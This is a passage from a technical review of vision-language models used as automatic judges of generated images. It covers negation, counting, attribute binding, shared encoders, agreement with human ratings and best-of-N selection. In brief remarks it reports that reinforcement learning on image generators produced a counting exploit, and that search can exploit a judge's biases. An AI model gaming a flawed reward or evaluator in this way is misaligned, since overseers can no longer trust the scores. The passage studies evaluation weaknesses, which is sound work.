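Suppose a model ignores "no". The first wrong caption then mentions only a person, who is in the picture, while the correct caption also mentions a fork, which isn't. The wrong caption therefore matches the picture better. If the correct caption is just "there is no fork", it becomes one of the worst matches.

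CLIP's choices fit this account. On images from VOC2007, a collection with 20 kinds of object, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was purely negative. Most of the contrastive models often chose captions that denied the presence of a visible object. Neither larger models nor newer ones such as SigLIP did better in the main comparison. CLIP's overall accuracy on COCO images is less certain because the paper gives 39.2% in its main text and 16.27% in an appendix table, without explaining the difference.

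Alhamoud and colleagues also tested the choice between images by adding a sentence such as "There is no fork in the image" to COCO captions. CLIP ranked the right image in its top five for 48.0% of these captions, compared with 54.8% without the addition. Because this test is mild, like ordinary retrieval, they then generated pairs of images that differ in whether a single object is present. On these pairs, adding negation lowered the score of NegCLIP, the version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on swapped captions, by 23.0 points. The score of ConCLIP, which was trained specifically on negated captions, fell by 18.0 points. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still describes negation as unresolved for models of this type.

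Question-answering models do better. LLaVA, an early one, clearly outperformed the CLIP models on NegBench's captions, although it uses a CLIP network to process images. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that this is because its language model had learned from text full of negations, while CLIP learned from web captions, which mostly describe what is there. LLaVA also had an easier task than a judge usually has, because it could compare all four captions at once.

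Models still have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to negate existing questions about images, producing 7,379 questions with two answer choices each, so chance accuracy is 50%. As a group, the 20 question-answering models tested did substantially worse on the negated questions than on the originals. Within model families, accuracy first fell and then rose as the models got larger.

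### Ignoring a word and giving the usual answer

Question-answering judges improve on contrastive ones most clearly in handling negation, though some of the weakness remains. Progress in counting depends on the subject, as GPT-5's results on chessboards and animals show. We can't tell from What'sUp how far newer models have improved on spatial relations. The best models of 2025 still had a strong tendency to give the usual answer, which affects search differently from ignoring a word.

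A judge that ignores "left" in "a mug to the left of a bowl" gives the same score whether the mug is on the left or the right. Ignoring "no" is worse, because "a red cube and no sphere" then reads like a request for both objects, and a contrastive judge will tend to give higher scores to images that contain a sphere.

A judge that gives the usual answer is responding to the wrong parts of the image. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. When they instead wrote the subject's name above the picture, accuracy fell by 4.49 points. They also asked yes-or-no questions about the altered pictures, as a judge might, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The correct answer was always "no", but the models gave it only 25.11% of the time.

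Search could exploit this. For the prompt "a dog with four legs", a more typical-looking dog in a more typical setting could raise the score even if the dog has five legs. This is an inference from how the models answered, since Vo and colleagues didn't run such a search. Asking the judge again would do little to prevent it, because o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave their most common answer 93% of the time over five runs. An instruction to rely only on what is visible raised accuracy by just 1.87 points.

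Prompts for unusual things cause a different problem. A judge that reports four legs for every dog will reject correct images of a five-legged dog along with the wrong ones, so search can't pick out the correct ones. The prompt might help by signalling that the number is unusual. GPT-4.1's accuracy on legs rose from 9.52% to 60.81% when it received two labelled examples and a hint that the number was unusual, but o4-mini reached only 8.30%, and its responses sometimes questioned the labels. Generators also tend to default to the usual number. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew four, so a batch of such images may contain few correct ones.

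The shortcut in the picture with 11 hearts and a printed "9" appeared when CLIP ranked existing images, with no generator involved. Reinforcement learning on image generators has also produced a counting exploit.

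## Where word binding is lost inside the models, and text encoders shared by generator and judge

The tests so far compare a model's final scores, so they can't locate the fault. The link between "red" and "cube" could be missing from the text vector or the image vector, or both vectors could contain it in forms that don't match. A small correction may be enough to fix a mismatch, but no later step can restore a link that a vector lacks. The location also matters for generators, because many process the prompt with the same kind of text network as the judges.

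### How a sum of word vectors loses the binding

A toy contrastive judge might use vectors of four numbers, one each for red, blue, cube and sphere. Each word sets its own number to 1, and the text encoder adds the word vectors. "Red cube, blue sphere" and "blue cube, red sphere" both become (1, 1, 1, 1), so every image gets the same score for both captions and the judge can't detect swapped colours. It can still detect a missing object, because an image with all four elements has a cosine of 1 with the caption vector, while an image without a sphere, (1, 1, 1, 0), has a cosine of 0.87.

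A network can keep the binding if it multiplies as well as adds. Let red and cube count as +1 and blue and sphere as −1, multiply colour by shape for each object, and average the two products. The first caption gives +1, because both products are +1, and the second gives −1. Now suppose the text network stores this result as a fifth number and the image network stores it as a sixth:

| | First four numbers | Fifth | Sixth |
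| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text: red cube, blue sphere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Text: blue cube, red sphere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Image: red cube, blue sphere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Image: blue cube, red sphere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −1 |

Each vector alone is now enough to tell which colour goes with which shape. But the cosine multiplies the text's fifth number by the image's fifth, and the text's sixth by the image's sixth. One number in each pair is always 0, so all four pairings of text and image score 0.8. Moving the text's fifth number into sixth place would give the correct pairings a score of 1 and the wrong ones 0.6.

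CLIP's text embeddings are close to sums of concept vectors. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) estimated a vector for each concept by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. Sums of these vectors explained 83% of the variance in the text embeddings of two-object scenes, but only 30% in the image embeddings. When the estimates took each object's position into account, the figures were 84% for text and 71% for images. Part of the text result comes from the architecture, since an untrained text network reached 39% without positions and 56% with them.

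CLIP's training rarely penalizes this, because few batches contain a swapped caption. The contrastive loss shows how small the penalty is. For an image I with caption C, it is

−log( exp(s(I, C)/τ) / Σ exp(s(I, C′)/τ) ),

where τ is a constant and the sum runs over every caption C′ in the batch. Suppose one caption in a million is a swapped version of C. A batch of 32,000, about the size CLIP used, then contains one roughly 3% of the time. In those batches, a tie between the two captions costs log 2, or 0.69. In all the others it costs nothing, so the average penalty is about 0.02.

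The rarity of near-misses in training is probably not the whole explanation. In *CLIP Won't Learn Object-Attribute*, Gurung and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on synthetic data and found that neither larger batches nor added hard negatives produced reliable binding. CLIP learned to bind almost perfectly only when they changed the data. Binding suffered when captions mentioned few attributes, left objects out or described only the most striking object. This makes sense because if the caption for a red cube and a blue sphere is just "a red cube", the model never has to work out which object is red.

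### Reading the binding back out of the vectors

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, measured how much of a caption its text vector preserves. They trained a T5 language model to reconstruct web captions from their vectors and then applied it to 18,100 new prompts, ranging from "a cat" to "an orange cat chasing a dog". They combined the nouns at random, as in "a crab lifting a rhino", so that the decoder couldn't rely on what usually happens. Only an exact reconstruction counted. These are some of the results, in percent:

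| Text encoder | All prompts, without counts and negations | Prompts like "an orange cat and a brown dog" | Wrong order when all words were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 13.2 | 17.8 | 51.8 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 28.5 | 23.6 | 55.5 |
| NegCLIP | 28.6 | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| SBERT (trained only on text) | 41.6 | 32.8 | 44.2 |

The last column covers prompts where an attribute has to be matched to the right object. Even when the decoder recovered all the words from CLIP's vector, it put them in the wrong order about half the time. A single vector can hold more than this. When Kamath and colleagues trained a T5 encoder to make captions recoverable, the decoder recovered 92.9% of the prompts exactly, although that encoder's vectors were also longer.

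They then checked whether matching tends to fail when text is lost, using 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word. When the decoder got at least one of the two captions wrong, the larger CLIP model failed the image score, the test of choosing the right image for each caption, 96% of the time. When the decoder got both captions right, CLIP still failed 59% of the time. So a good text vector seems necessary but isn't enough. For example, the decoder recovered 92.3% of prompts like "a cat on the left" from the text vectors of a CLIP variant whose text network started out as a language model, yet that variant had an image score of 1% on the matching photographs.

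Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, located the main fault in how CLIP matches images with text. Using computer-generated scenes with two objects, they trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the colour of a particular object from CLIP's frozen vectors, and tested them on combinations of colour and object that were not in their training set. On CLEVR, which shows simple coloured shapes, the probes named the right colour out of eight for 96% of images and 100% of texts. But CLIP itself chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. On PUG:SPARE, which shows animals, the probes got 95% and 100%, and CLIP got 50%.

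This is the situation in the six-number example, and the same remedy works. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix that transforms the text vectors before the comparison, using swapped captions as hard negatives and leaving both of CLIP's networks unchanged. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The gains were much smaller on ordinary photographs, where a matrix trained on COCO captions raised accuracy from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribution cases and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps. Retraining all of CLIP, as in NegCLIP, gives 71% and 75%, so the matrix achieves most of what retraining does, but neither comes close to human accuracy. Unlike COCO captions, the synthetic captions name every object with its colour, as Gurung and colleagues' results suggest training captions should.

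High probe accuracy is also weaker evidence of binding than it seems. Koishigarina and colleagues trained control networks to register which attributes are present without linking them to objects, and probes still got 66% on the image vectors and 85% on the text vectors. Uselis and colleagues ran similar tests on completely untrained networks, and probes identified objects from the vectors with 60% accuracy for text and 71% for images. A trained probe can evidently extract a lot from almost any rich vector, though CLIP's results are still clearly higher. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept sums from CLIP's vectors, probes could still identify the objects from the small remainder, with 99% accuracy for text and 85% for images, which shows that the remainder contains the binding.

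### Disagreement about the location

Kamath and colleagues blame the text vector, while Koishigarina and colleagues blame the matching. Their tasks differ enough for both to be partly right. Reconstructing "an orange cat and a brown dog" word for word from one vector is far harder than choosing one of eight colours for an object already given to the probe. For short prompts about familiar things, the probes suggest that the vectors contain the binding information but CLIP's comparison fails to use it. In more crowded scenes, the image vector becomes a problem too. As the number of objects grew, the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%, while the text probes stayed above 80%. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes* (Aravindan, 2025) traces binding failures to specific neurons and patterns of spatial attention within the networks.

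New combinations add another difficulty. The two-object experiment in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis and colleagues, 2022) tests binding and generalization to new combinations at once, which Koishigarina and colleagues give as one reason its results differ from theirs. Uselis and colleagues tested generalization by training small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes. For combinations left out of the training, the predicted vectors usually had the right colours and shapes, but for images, probes identified the right objects in at most 20% of cases. CLIP seems to learn something specific for each combination instead of a rule for building "red cube" out of "red" and "cube". If the text and image networks each do this separately, there is little to make their vectors match for a combination absent from their training.

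It's not clear whether contrastive models have to lose track of which attribute belongs to which object. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that they do, because CLIP's embedding space gives a scene the same vector even if the objects swap attributes. Uselis and colleagues dispute this. They trained small CLIP-style models from scratch on synthetic scenes, and the models recognized objects with unseen combinations of attributes almost perfectly once training covered enough of the other combinations. With 400 possible objects, they had to train on about half of them, and with 125,000, on between 30% and 40%. Across about 500 models, those that generalized best had vectors that fitted a formula with products, like the one in the six-number example. So a model that compares the outputs of two separate networks by cosine can bind attributes to objects, at least in synthetic scenes with complete captions.

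### The same fault in generators

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), by Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, describes unCLIP, the OpenAI design behind DALL·E 2. One network, the prior, turns the caption into a CLIP image vector, and a second, the decoder, turns that vector into a picture. Ramesh and colleagues report that unCLIP is worse at binding than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator that does not use the CLIP image vector, and give the example prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube".

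Ramesh and colleagues also encoded existing pictures with CLIP and had the decoder rebuild them. The results often had the colours on the wrong objects. This test starts from a picture, so the fault must lie in the image vector or in the decoder. They suspect the vector, because CLIP "does not explicitly bind attributes to objects". The later probing results make it plausible that the decoder is also at fault, since the vector may contain the binding in a form that the decoder didn't learn to use. They also gave the decoder the caption directly, partly in the hope that this would supply the binding, but it helped little. All of this rests on sample images, with no count of how often each system fails.

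*Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) examines experimentally the vectors that Stable Diffusion receives from CLIP's text network. Stable Diffusion always takes 77 vectors, so it pads short prompts with copies of the end-of-text token. Each vector depends on the tokens before it, so the padding vectors also contain information about the prompt. When Zhuang and colleagues combined the end and padding vectors from "apple" with the other vectors from "blue apple", Stable Diffusion ignored the colour and made a realistic apple. In a prompt with a bird and a car, the two words affected separate regions of the image, but some padding vectors affected both regions. Zhuang and colleagues see this as the cause of colours leaking between objects.

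Their remedy, Magnet, changes only the text vectors. It shifts the vector of each object word towards its own attribute and away from the attributes of the other objects. Human annotators checked ten images for each of 240 prompts and found the right attribute on 59.1% of generated objects with plain Stable Diffusion and 74.0% with Magnet. The image network stayed the same, so the gain shows that the text vectors cause a substantial part of the misbinding. The remaining errors, on about a quarter of objects, could come from either the text encoder or the image network.

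### Components that generators and judges share

The table groups well-known generators and judges by the pretrained model that they use to process the prompt.

| Component | Generators | Judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | Stable Diffusion 1, unCLIP, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 | CLIPScore, Human Preference Score (versions 1 and 2), PickScore, GenEval's colour check |
| T5 | Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 | |
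| BLIP | | ImageReward |
| Qwen vision-language models | Qwen-Image (Qwen2.5-VL), Qwen-Image-2.0 (Qwen3-VL) | HPSv3 (Qwen2-VL) |
| GPT-OSS | Lens | |
| GPT-4.1 | | VQAScore, as Zhu and colleagues ran it |

Stable Diffusion 1 and PickScore both use CLIP, and Qwen-Image and HPSv3 both use a Qwen model. ImageReward and GPT-4.1 share no component with any generator listed. Models in the same row don't necessarily have the same weights. In the reconstruction test, the decoder recovered twice as many captions from one CLIP model as from the other, and the three Qwen models are successive versions. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also use T5 to encode the prompt, so they depend less on CLIP than Stable Diffusion 1 does.

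### Do shared encoders cause shared errors?

A natural inference is that a judge built on CLIP will pass the very mistakes that a generator built on CLIP makes. The evidence shows that each side fails. It doesn't show that they fail on the same images, which is what matters for false passes:

share of false passes = P(generator misbinds) × P(judge accepts, given that the generator misbinds).

Suppose the generator misbinds 30 out of 100 prompts and the judge can't detect misbinding on 30 of those 100. About 9 misbound images will pass if the two sets of 30 prompts are unrelated, and all 30 will pass if the sets are identical.

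unCLIP contains the closest link between the two sides. Its prior generates two candidate image vectors and keeps the one with the higher dot product with CLIP's text vector, so CLIP acts as a small judge inside the generator. If that dot product hardly responds to swapped colours, this step can't remove them. Ramesh and colleagues didn't measure its effect on binding, though.

Several results above count against a simple version of the hypothesis. CLIPScore uses one vector for the whole text, so it doesn't use the padding vectors that Zhuang and colleagues blame in Stable Diffusion. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix that made CLIP good at detecting swapped colours in synthetic scenes without changing either of its networks, so a judge can share a generator's encoder without sharing its binding failures. A judge that scores at chance on swaps, as CLIP does on PUG:SPARE, will miss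 them whichever generator made them.

A generator and a judge could also make the same errors without sharing any components. Zhuang and colleagues found that CLIP's text vectors favour natural combinations such as "yellow banana" over "blue banana". Other models may well have learned the same bias from similar web data, so both the generator and the judge could fail on blue bananas.

A crossed experiment could separate these explanations. It would use two generators that differ only in their text encoder, such as CLIP and T5, and two judges that differ in the same way. Both generators would get the same compositional prompts, people would mark the images with wrong binding, and both judges would score those images. Comparing unCLIP with GLIDE varies only the generator, and the trained matrix varies only the judge. Stable Diffusion 1 and Qwen-Image would make a poor pair because they also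 differ in size, design and training data.

The result to look for is not simply whether the CLIP judge accepts many of the CLIP generator's errors. Suppose the judges accepted these shares of the wrongly bound images:

| | CLIP generator | T5 generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP judge | 50% | 40% |
| T5 judge | 30% | 20% |

The CLIP pair has the most false passes because the CLIP judge accepts 20 percentage points more errors than the T5 judge from either generator, and both judges accept 10 points more errors from the CLIP generator than from the T5 generator. These two differences explain the result without any effect from sharing an encoder. If a shared encoder caused a shared blind spot, each judge would accept more errors from the generator with its own encoder than these differences predict. For example, the T5 judge might accept 35% of the T5 generator's errors instead of 20%.

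## How well automatic scores agree with human raters

Researchers usually validate a judge by having people rate a set of generated images and checking how closely the judge's scores follow the ratings. If both sides give a verdict of right or wrong, the simplest measure is the percentage of images on which they agree. For graded scores, researchers often use a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the raters put the images in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Kendall's version, written τ, works on pairs of images:

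τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge and the raters agree about which image is better, or agree that the two are equally good.

All of these are averages, so a judge can do well on them without being able to check binding. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of images. In 80 pairs, the worse image lacks an object from the prompt, and in the other 20 it has all the objects but with swapped colours. Judge A is good at noticing missing objects and guesses about colours. Judge B is a little worse at objects but can check binding:

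| | Missing object (80 pairs) | Swapped colours (20 pairs) | All 100 pairs | τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 76 right | 10 right | 86% | 0.72 |
| Judge B | 68 right | 18 right | 86% | 0.72 |

The overall figures are identical, but τ on the swapped pairs alone is 0 for judge A and 0.8 for judge B. If a generator already draws all the objects reliably, only the swapped pairs still matter, and judge A is useless for choosing among the generator's images.

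### Judges that ask about the parts of a prompt

TIFA scores an image by the share of questions about the prompt that a model answers correctly. Hu and colleagues validated it on 800 images, using 160 prompts and one image per prompt from each of five generators, ranging from minDALL-E to Stable Diffusion 2.1. Two people rated each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the text. Spearman's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore. Even with the weakest of five question-answering models, TIFA reached 0.49.

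The raters' instructions make these figures less informative about binding. Raters had to count missing or misrepresented elements, treat objects as more important than attributes, and regard all of an object's attributes and relations as lost if the object was missing. For "a red cube beside a blue sphere", an image without the cube also loses "red" and "beside", while an image with swapped colours loses only two attributes, which count for less. Missing objects probably account for much of the variation in the ratings, as in the 80 pairs above.

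Hu and colleagues also had people answer 1,029 of TIFA's questions about 126 images. The best question-answering model, mPLUG, gave the same answer as people 84.5% of the time. At about eight questions per image, it averaged more than one wrong answer per image. People agreed with each other more on these questions than on the 1-to-5 ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.88 for the questions and 0.67 for the ratings.

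Some of TIFA's errors come from its questions. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out that "is there a blue motorcycle?" covers two things at once, so a "no" could mean a missing motorcycle or a wrong colour. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" both check for the same thing, so the score counts it twice. Models also give contradictory answers, such as that there is no motorcycle and that the motorcycle is blue.

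Their method, DSG, uses a language model to break the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false, turn each into a yes-or-no question, and record which questions depend on which. For the running example, the statements would be that there is a cube, there is a sphere, the cube is red, the sphere is blue, and the cube is beside the sphere. "Is the cube red?" depends on "is there a cube?", so the program skips the first question if the answer to the second is "no". Every statement about an attribute names the object it belongs to, which rules out a question like "is there anything red?"

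Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts found that 96.5% of DSG's questions covered a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's, and that 97.5% were not duplicates, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's. But when Lin and colleagues ran DSG on Winoground with the question-answering model LLaVA-1.5, the model answered "yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". A judge with this tendency will produce many false passes, even if the questions are well written.

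### GenEval and the choice of images

Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations on 1,200 images to validate GenEval, the judge built on an object detector. Annotators listed the objects in each image and gave the number, colours and relative positions of those named in the prompt. GenEval agreed with them on 83% of images, while two annotators agreed with each other on 88%. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. The generated images came from only two models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd's IF-XL, and GenEval agrees with people less often on images from newer models.

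CLIPScore agreed with the annotators on 80% of images, which seems surprisingly close. It had some help, since Ghosh and colleagues tried several CLIP models, used the one that agreed best with the annotators, and chose the best pass threshold separately for each kind of prompt. Percentage agreement can also look high by default. If 80% of the images for some kind of prompt are wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with people 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

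κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Ghosh and colleagues report kappa for prompts with two objects in different colours, including versions of GenEval that omit parts of its colour check:

| Compared with annotators on attribute binding | κ |
| --- | --- |
| Another annotator | 0.65 |
| GenEval | 0.49 |
| GenEval without cropping to the object | 0.47 |
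| GenEval without greying out the background | 0.33 |
| GenEval with neither | 0.01 |
| CLIPScore | 0.47 |

The agreement score of 0.01 is direct evidence about binding in generated images. In that version, CLIP has to identify the colour of one object from the whole picture, and it agrees with people no better than chance. The same version reaches 0.32 on pictures of a single coloured object, so CLIP can partly recognise colours, but the agreement disappears when there is a second object in another colour. Hiding the second object restores most of the lost agreement.

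CLIPScore also uses the whole picture, so its kappa of 0.47 is odd. The choice of images probably explains it. Generators made only 800 of the 1,200 images. CLIP retrieved the other 400 from the web for the prompts, and few web images show something like a blue cow. GenEval counted none of the retrieved images for two-colour prompts as correct. Across all kinds of prompt, the retrieved images had an average CLIPScore of 27.8, compared with about 36 for the two generators. So CLIPScore could get much of its kappa just by scoring the retrieved images lower, without distinguishing correct from swapped colours in the generated ones.

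### How T2I-CompBench scores an image

Many experiments on binding report scores from T2I-CompBench (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that uses different judges for different kinds of prompt.

For colours, shapes and textures, it uses the question-answering model BLIP-VQA. The program splits the prompt into phrases that each contain one object and its attribute, asks about each phrase separately, and multiplies the probabilities of "yes":

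score = P("yes" | image, "a red cube?") × P("yes" | image, "a blue sphere?").

If BLIP-VQA gives 0.9 to both questions for a correct image and 0.2 to both for one with swapped colours, multiplying them gives scores of 0.81 and 0.04. Each question names only one colour, so the model can't attach the other colour to the wrong noun. But the model still receives the whole image. If it responds to anything red and to any cube, it can answer "yes" to "a red cube?" when the red object is the sphere.

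For spatial relations, an object detector called UniDet locates the two objects, and a rule compares the centres of their boxes, much as in GenEval. CLIPScore handles other relations, such as "holding" or "looking at". The most compositional prompts, called complex prompts, combine attributes and relations. Their score is the average of BLIP-VQA, UniDet and CLIPScore, so a third of it comes from CLIPScore, a contrastive judge.

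The prompts also have weaknesses. *GenAI-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that 40% of the 1,000 texture prompts use the word "metallic", and that some prompts written by ChatGPT contain phrases that can't be checked against an image, such as "a natural symbol of rebirth and renewal".

### Agreement by type of prompt

Some real judges closely resemble the invented judge A. Lin and colleagues tested the same judges on human-rated sets of generated images and on Winoground. The first two columns below show the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen image that people accepted outscores a randomly chosen image that they rejected. DrawBench is a set of prompts for testing generators, and COCO-T2I uses image captions as prompts. The last column is Winoground's image score, the share of items where the judge picks the right image for both captions.

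| | DrawBench | COCO-T2I | Winoground, image score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| CLIPScore | 49.1 | 63.7 | 11.5 |
| PickScore | 72.3 | 61.5 | 12.5 |
| ImageReward | 70.4 | 77.0 | 15.3 |
| DSG with LLaVA-1.5 | 78.8 | 76.2 | 16.8 |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 57.5 |

CLIP-FlanT5 is the question-answering model that Lin and colleagues trained for VQAScore. DSG comes within seven points of it on DrawBench but falls below chance on Winoground, where a judge can't succeed by spotting missing objects. The DrawBench scores alone would give little reason to avoid DSG. The comparison is imperfect because Winoground uses photographs, while the other two benchmarks use generated images.

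GenAI-Bench avoids that difficulty by dividing one set of generated images by type of prompt. Professional designers supplied 1,600 prompts, and Li and colleagues tagged each with every skill it requires. Three people rated each image from six generators on a scale from 1, no match at all, to 5, an exact match. Including ratings of videos, there were 38,400 in total, and Krippendorff's alpha for the images was 0.72. These are some of the pairwise accuracies, in percent:

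| | Attributes | Spatial relations | Counting | Negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore | 46.8 | 49.3 | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| Human Preference Score v2 | 48.4 | 49.6 | 53.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageReward | 55.8 | 58.3 | 56.3 | 46.6 |
| PickScore | 57.7 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 47.9 |
| BLIP-VQA, as in T2I-CompBench | 58.9 | 56.8 | 55.3 | 44.1 |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 59.2 | 58.3 |
| VQAScore with GPT-4o | 69.3 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 64.0 |

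Chance accuracy differs from 50% here because the raters often gave two images the same rating. If they tied on 20% of pairs, a judge that ordered images at random, with no ties, would be right on 40% of pairs. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by counting small differences in a judge's score as ties, using the cut-off that worked best for each judge. The figures are therefore better for comparing judges than for deciding whether one beats chance.

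VQAScore leads in every column, and a stronger question-answering model improves it further. PickScore and ImageReward score about ten points lower on negation than on attributes, and BLIP-VQA almost 15 points lower, while VQAScore drops only about five with either model. This fits the earlier tests, in which contrastive models mostly ignored "no" and question-answering models did better. BLIP-VQA comes third for attributes in this selection, which supports T2I-CompBench's choice of it over CLIPScore, though VQAScore would have been a better choice. "Attributes" is a broad tag that includes materials, ages and emotions, and many prompts with attributes need no binding, so none of these figures measures performance on swapped colours alone.

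Pairwise accuracy may also understate how useful a judge is for search. The metric compares images for different prompts as well as images for the same prompt, so a judge has to score images for all prompts on a common scale. Cho and colleagues note that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic picture but high for pixel art. Best-of-N compares images for a single prompt, so differences between prompts don't affect it.

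A fixed pass threshold needs a common scale, which VQAScore also lacks. On prompts with attributes, Stable Diffusion 2.1 got an average human rating of 3.2 and an average VQAScore of 0.75. On prompts with negation, DALL-E 3 got a similar average human rating, 3.0, but an average VQAScore of 0.49. With a threshold of 0.6, typical Stable Diffusion images would pass and typical DALL-E 3 images would fail, although people rated them about equally. A rating of 3 means an image has several minor discrepancies, so many of the images that passed should have failed under a strict reading of the prompt.

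Li and colleagues also examined images on which VQAScore and the raters disagreed. VQAScore miscounted large numbers of objects, overlooked small details, and misread ambiguous wording, for example by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs.

### Ratings that depend on the question

Human ratings also vary with the prompts and the form raters fill in. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured these effects using about 108,000 annotations on images that four generators made from 2,000 prompts. Half of the prompts came from existing datasets, and a language model wrote most of the others to cover twelve skills, such as colour, counting and spatial relations.

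Raters judged the images in four ways. They gave an overall rating, judged the prompt word by word, answered DSG's questions themselves, or compared two images side by side. For the prompts from existing datasets, the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

| | Overall rating | Word by word | DSG's questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
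| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second with the first two forms and last with the third. The overall ratings of its images were the least reliable in the table, with an alpha of 0.36, while every other alpha was above 0.5. On the prompts written for particular skills, Muse came first and Stable Diffusion 1.5 last with all three forms, so the choice of prompts changed the winner. A significance test found that some of these differences were not reliable, including the gap between the averages of Muse and Stable Diffusion XL on the prompts from existing datasets.

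If two sets of human ratings rank generators differently, a judge that agrees with one set will disagree with the other. Wiles and colleagues found that a judge could outperform other judges in one setting and do worse than them in another. They therefore recommend testing judges on three separate tasks: ranking generators, choosing the better of two images, and scoring a single image accurately. Best-of-N depends on choosing the better image, and a pass threshold depends on scoring single images accurately. A judge can rank generators well, which is what benchmarks are usually for, and still do both of the other tasks badly, because errors on individual images tend to cancel out in a generator's average.

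Raters agreed more closely when they judged words or answered questions than when they compared images side by side. These more specific forms also test binding better, because a rater who answers "is the cube red?" has to check the cube, while one who chooses between two images may prefer the sharper one. Wiles and colleagues also kept only the prompts on which raters mostly agreed, 1,256 of the 2,000. The different forms then gave more consistent rankings, but Wiles and colleagues warn that the remaining prompts may be easier. High agreement between a judge and people can therefore partly result from leaving out prompts on which raters disagree.

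### Ordinary images and top-scoring images

These studies used images more or less as the generators produced them. TIFA's validation had one image per prompt from each of five generators, and GenAI-Bench had one from each of six. The generators differed greatly in quality. On GenAI-Bench's simpler prompts, for example, average human ratings ranged from 3.2 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 4.3 for DALL-E 3. A judge that could only identify which generator made an image would therefore show some agreement with the raters. That ability doesn't help in best-of-N with a single generator, because all the candidates come from the same one. Li and colleagues later collected ratings for nine images per prompt from the same generator, which is closer to what search requires.

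Search also uses only the images with the highest scores. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 980 of 1,000 images and wrongly passes the other 20. Its agreement is 98% wherever those 20 rank. But a search that keeps the highest-scoring image will always return one of them if they have the 20 highest scores, and never if they fall just above the pass threshold. To find out where they rank, people have to rate the images that the judge scores highest, because a random sample of 100 images would contain only about two of the 20.

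## What selection does to a judge's errors

The damage from a judge's false passes depends on how often the generator is right and on where the wrong images fall among the judge's scores. Some arithmetic shows both effects.

### Judges that only pass or fail images

For a given prompt, let p be the share of the generator's images that are correct. The judge passes correct images at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Of all the images, a share pt is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. So among the images that pass,

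share correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If the generator binds colours correctly in 30% of its images and the judge passes 95% of those, the result depends on f:

| Wrong images that pass (f) | Share correct among passed images |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 80% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 95% | 30% |

In the last row, the judge passes correct and wrong images equally often, so the result is no better than the generator's own rate.

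Generating more images doesn't raise these figures. It only makes it more likely that at least one image passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct image when a program generates N images and picks at random among those that pass:

chance of success = share correct × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s is the share of all images that pass. With f = 10%, the chance is 28.5% for one image, 66% for four and 80% for sixteen. With f = 60%, it reaches 40% at four images and stays there.

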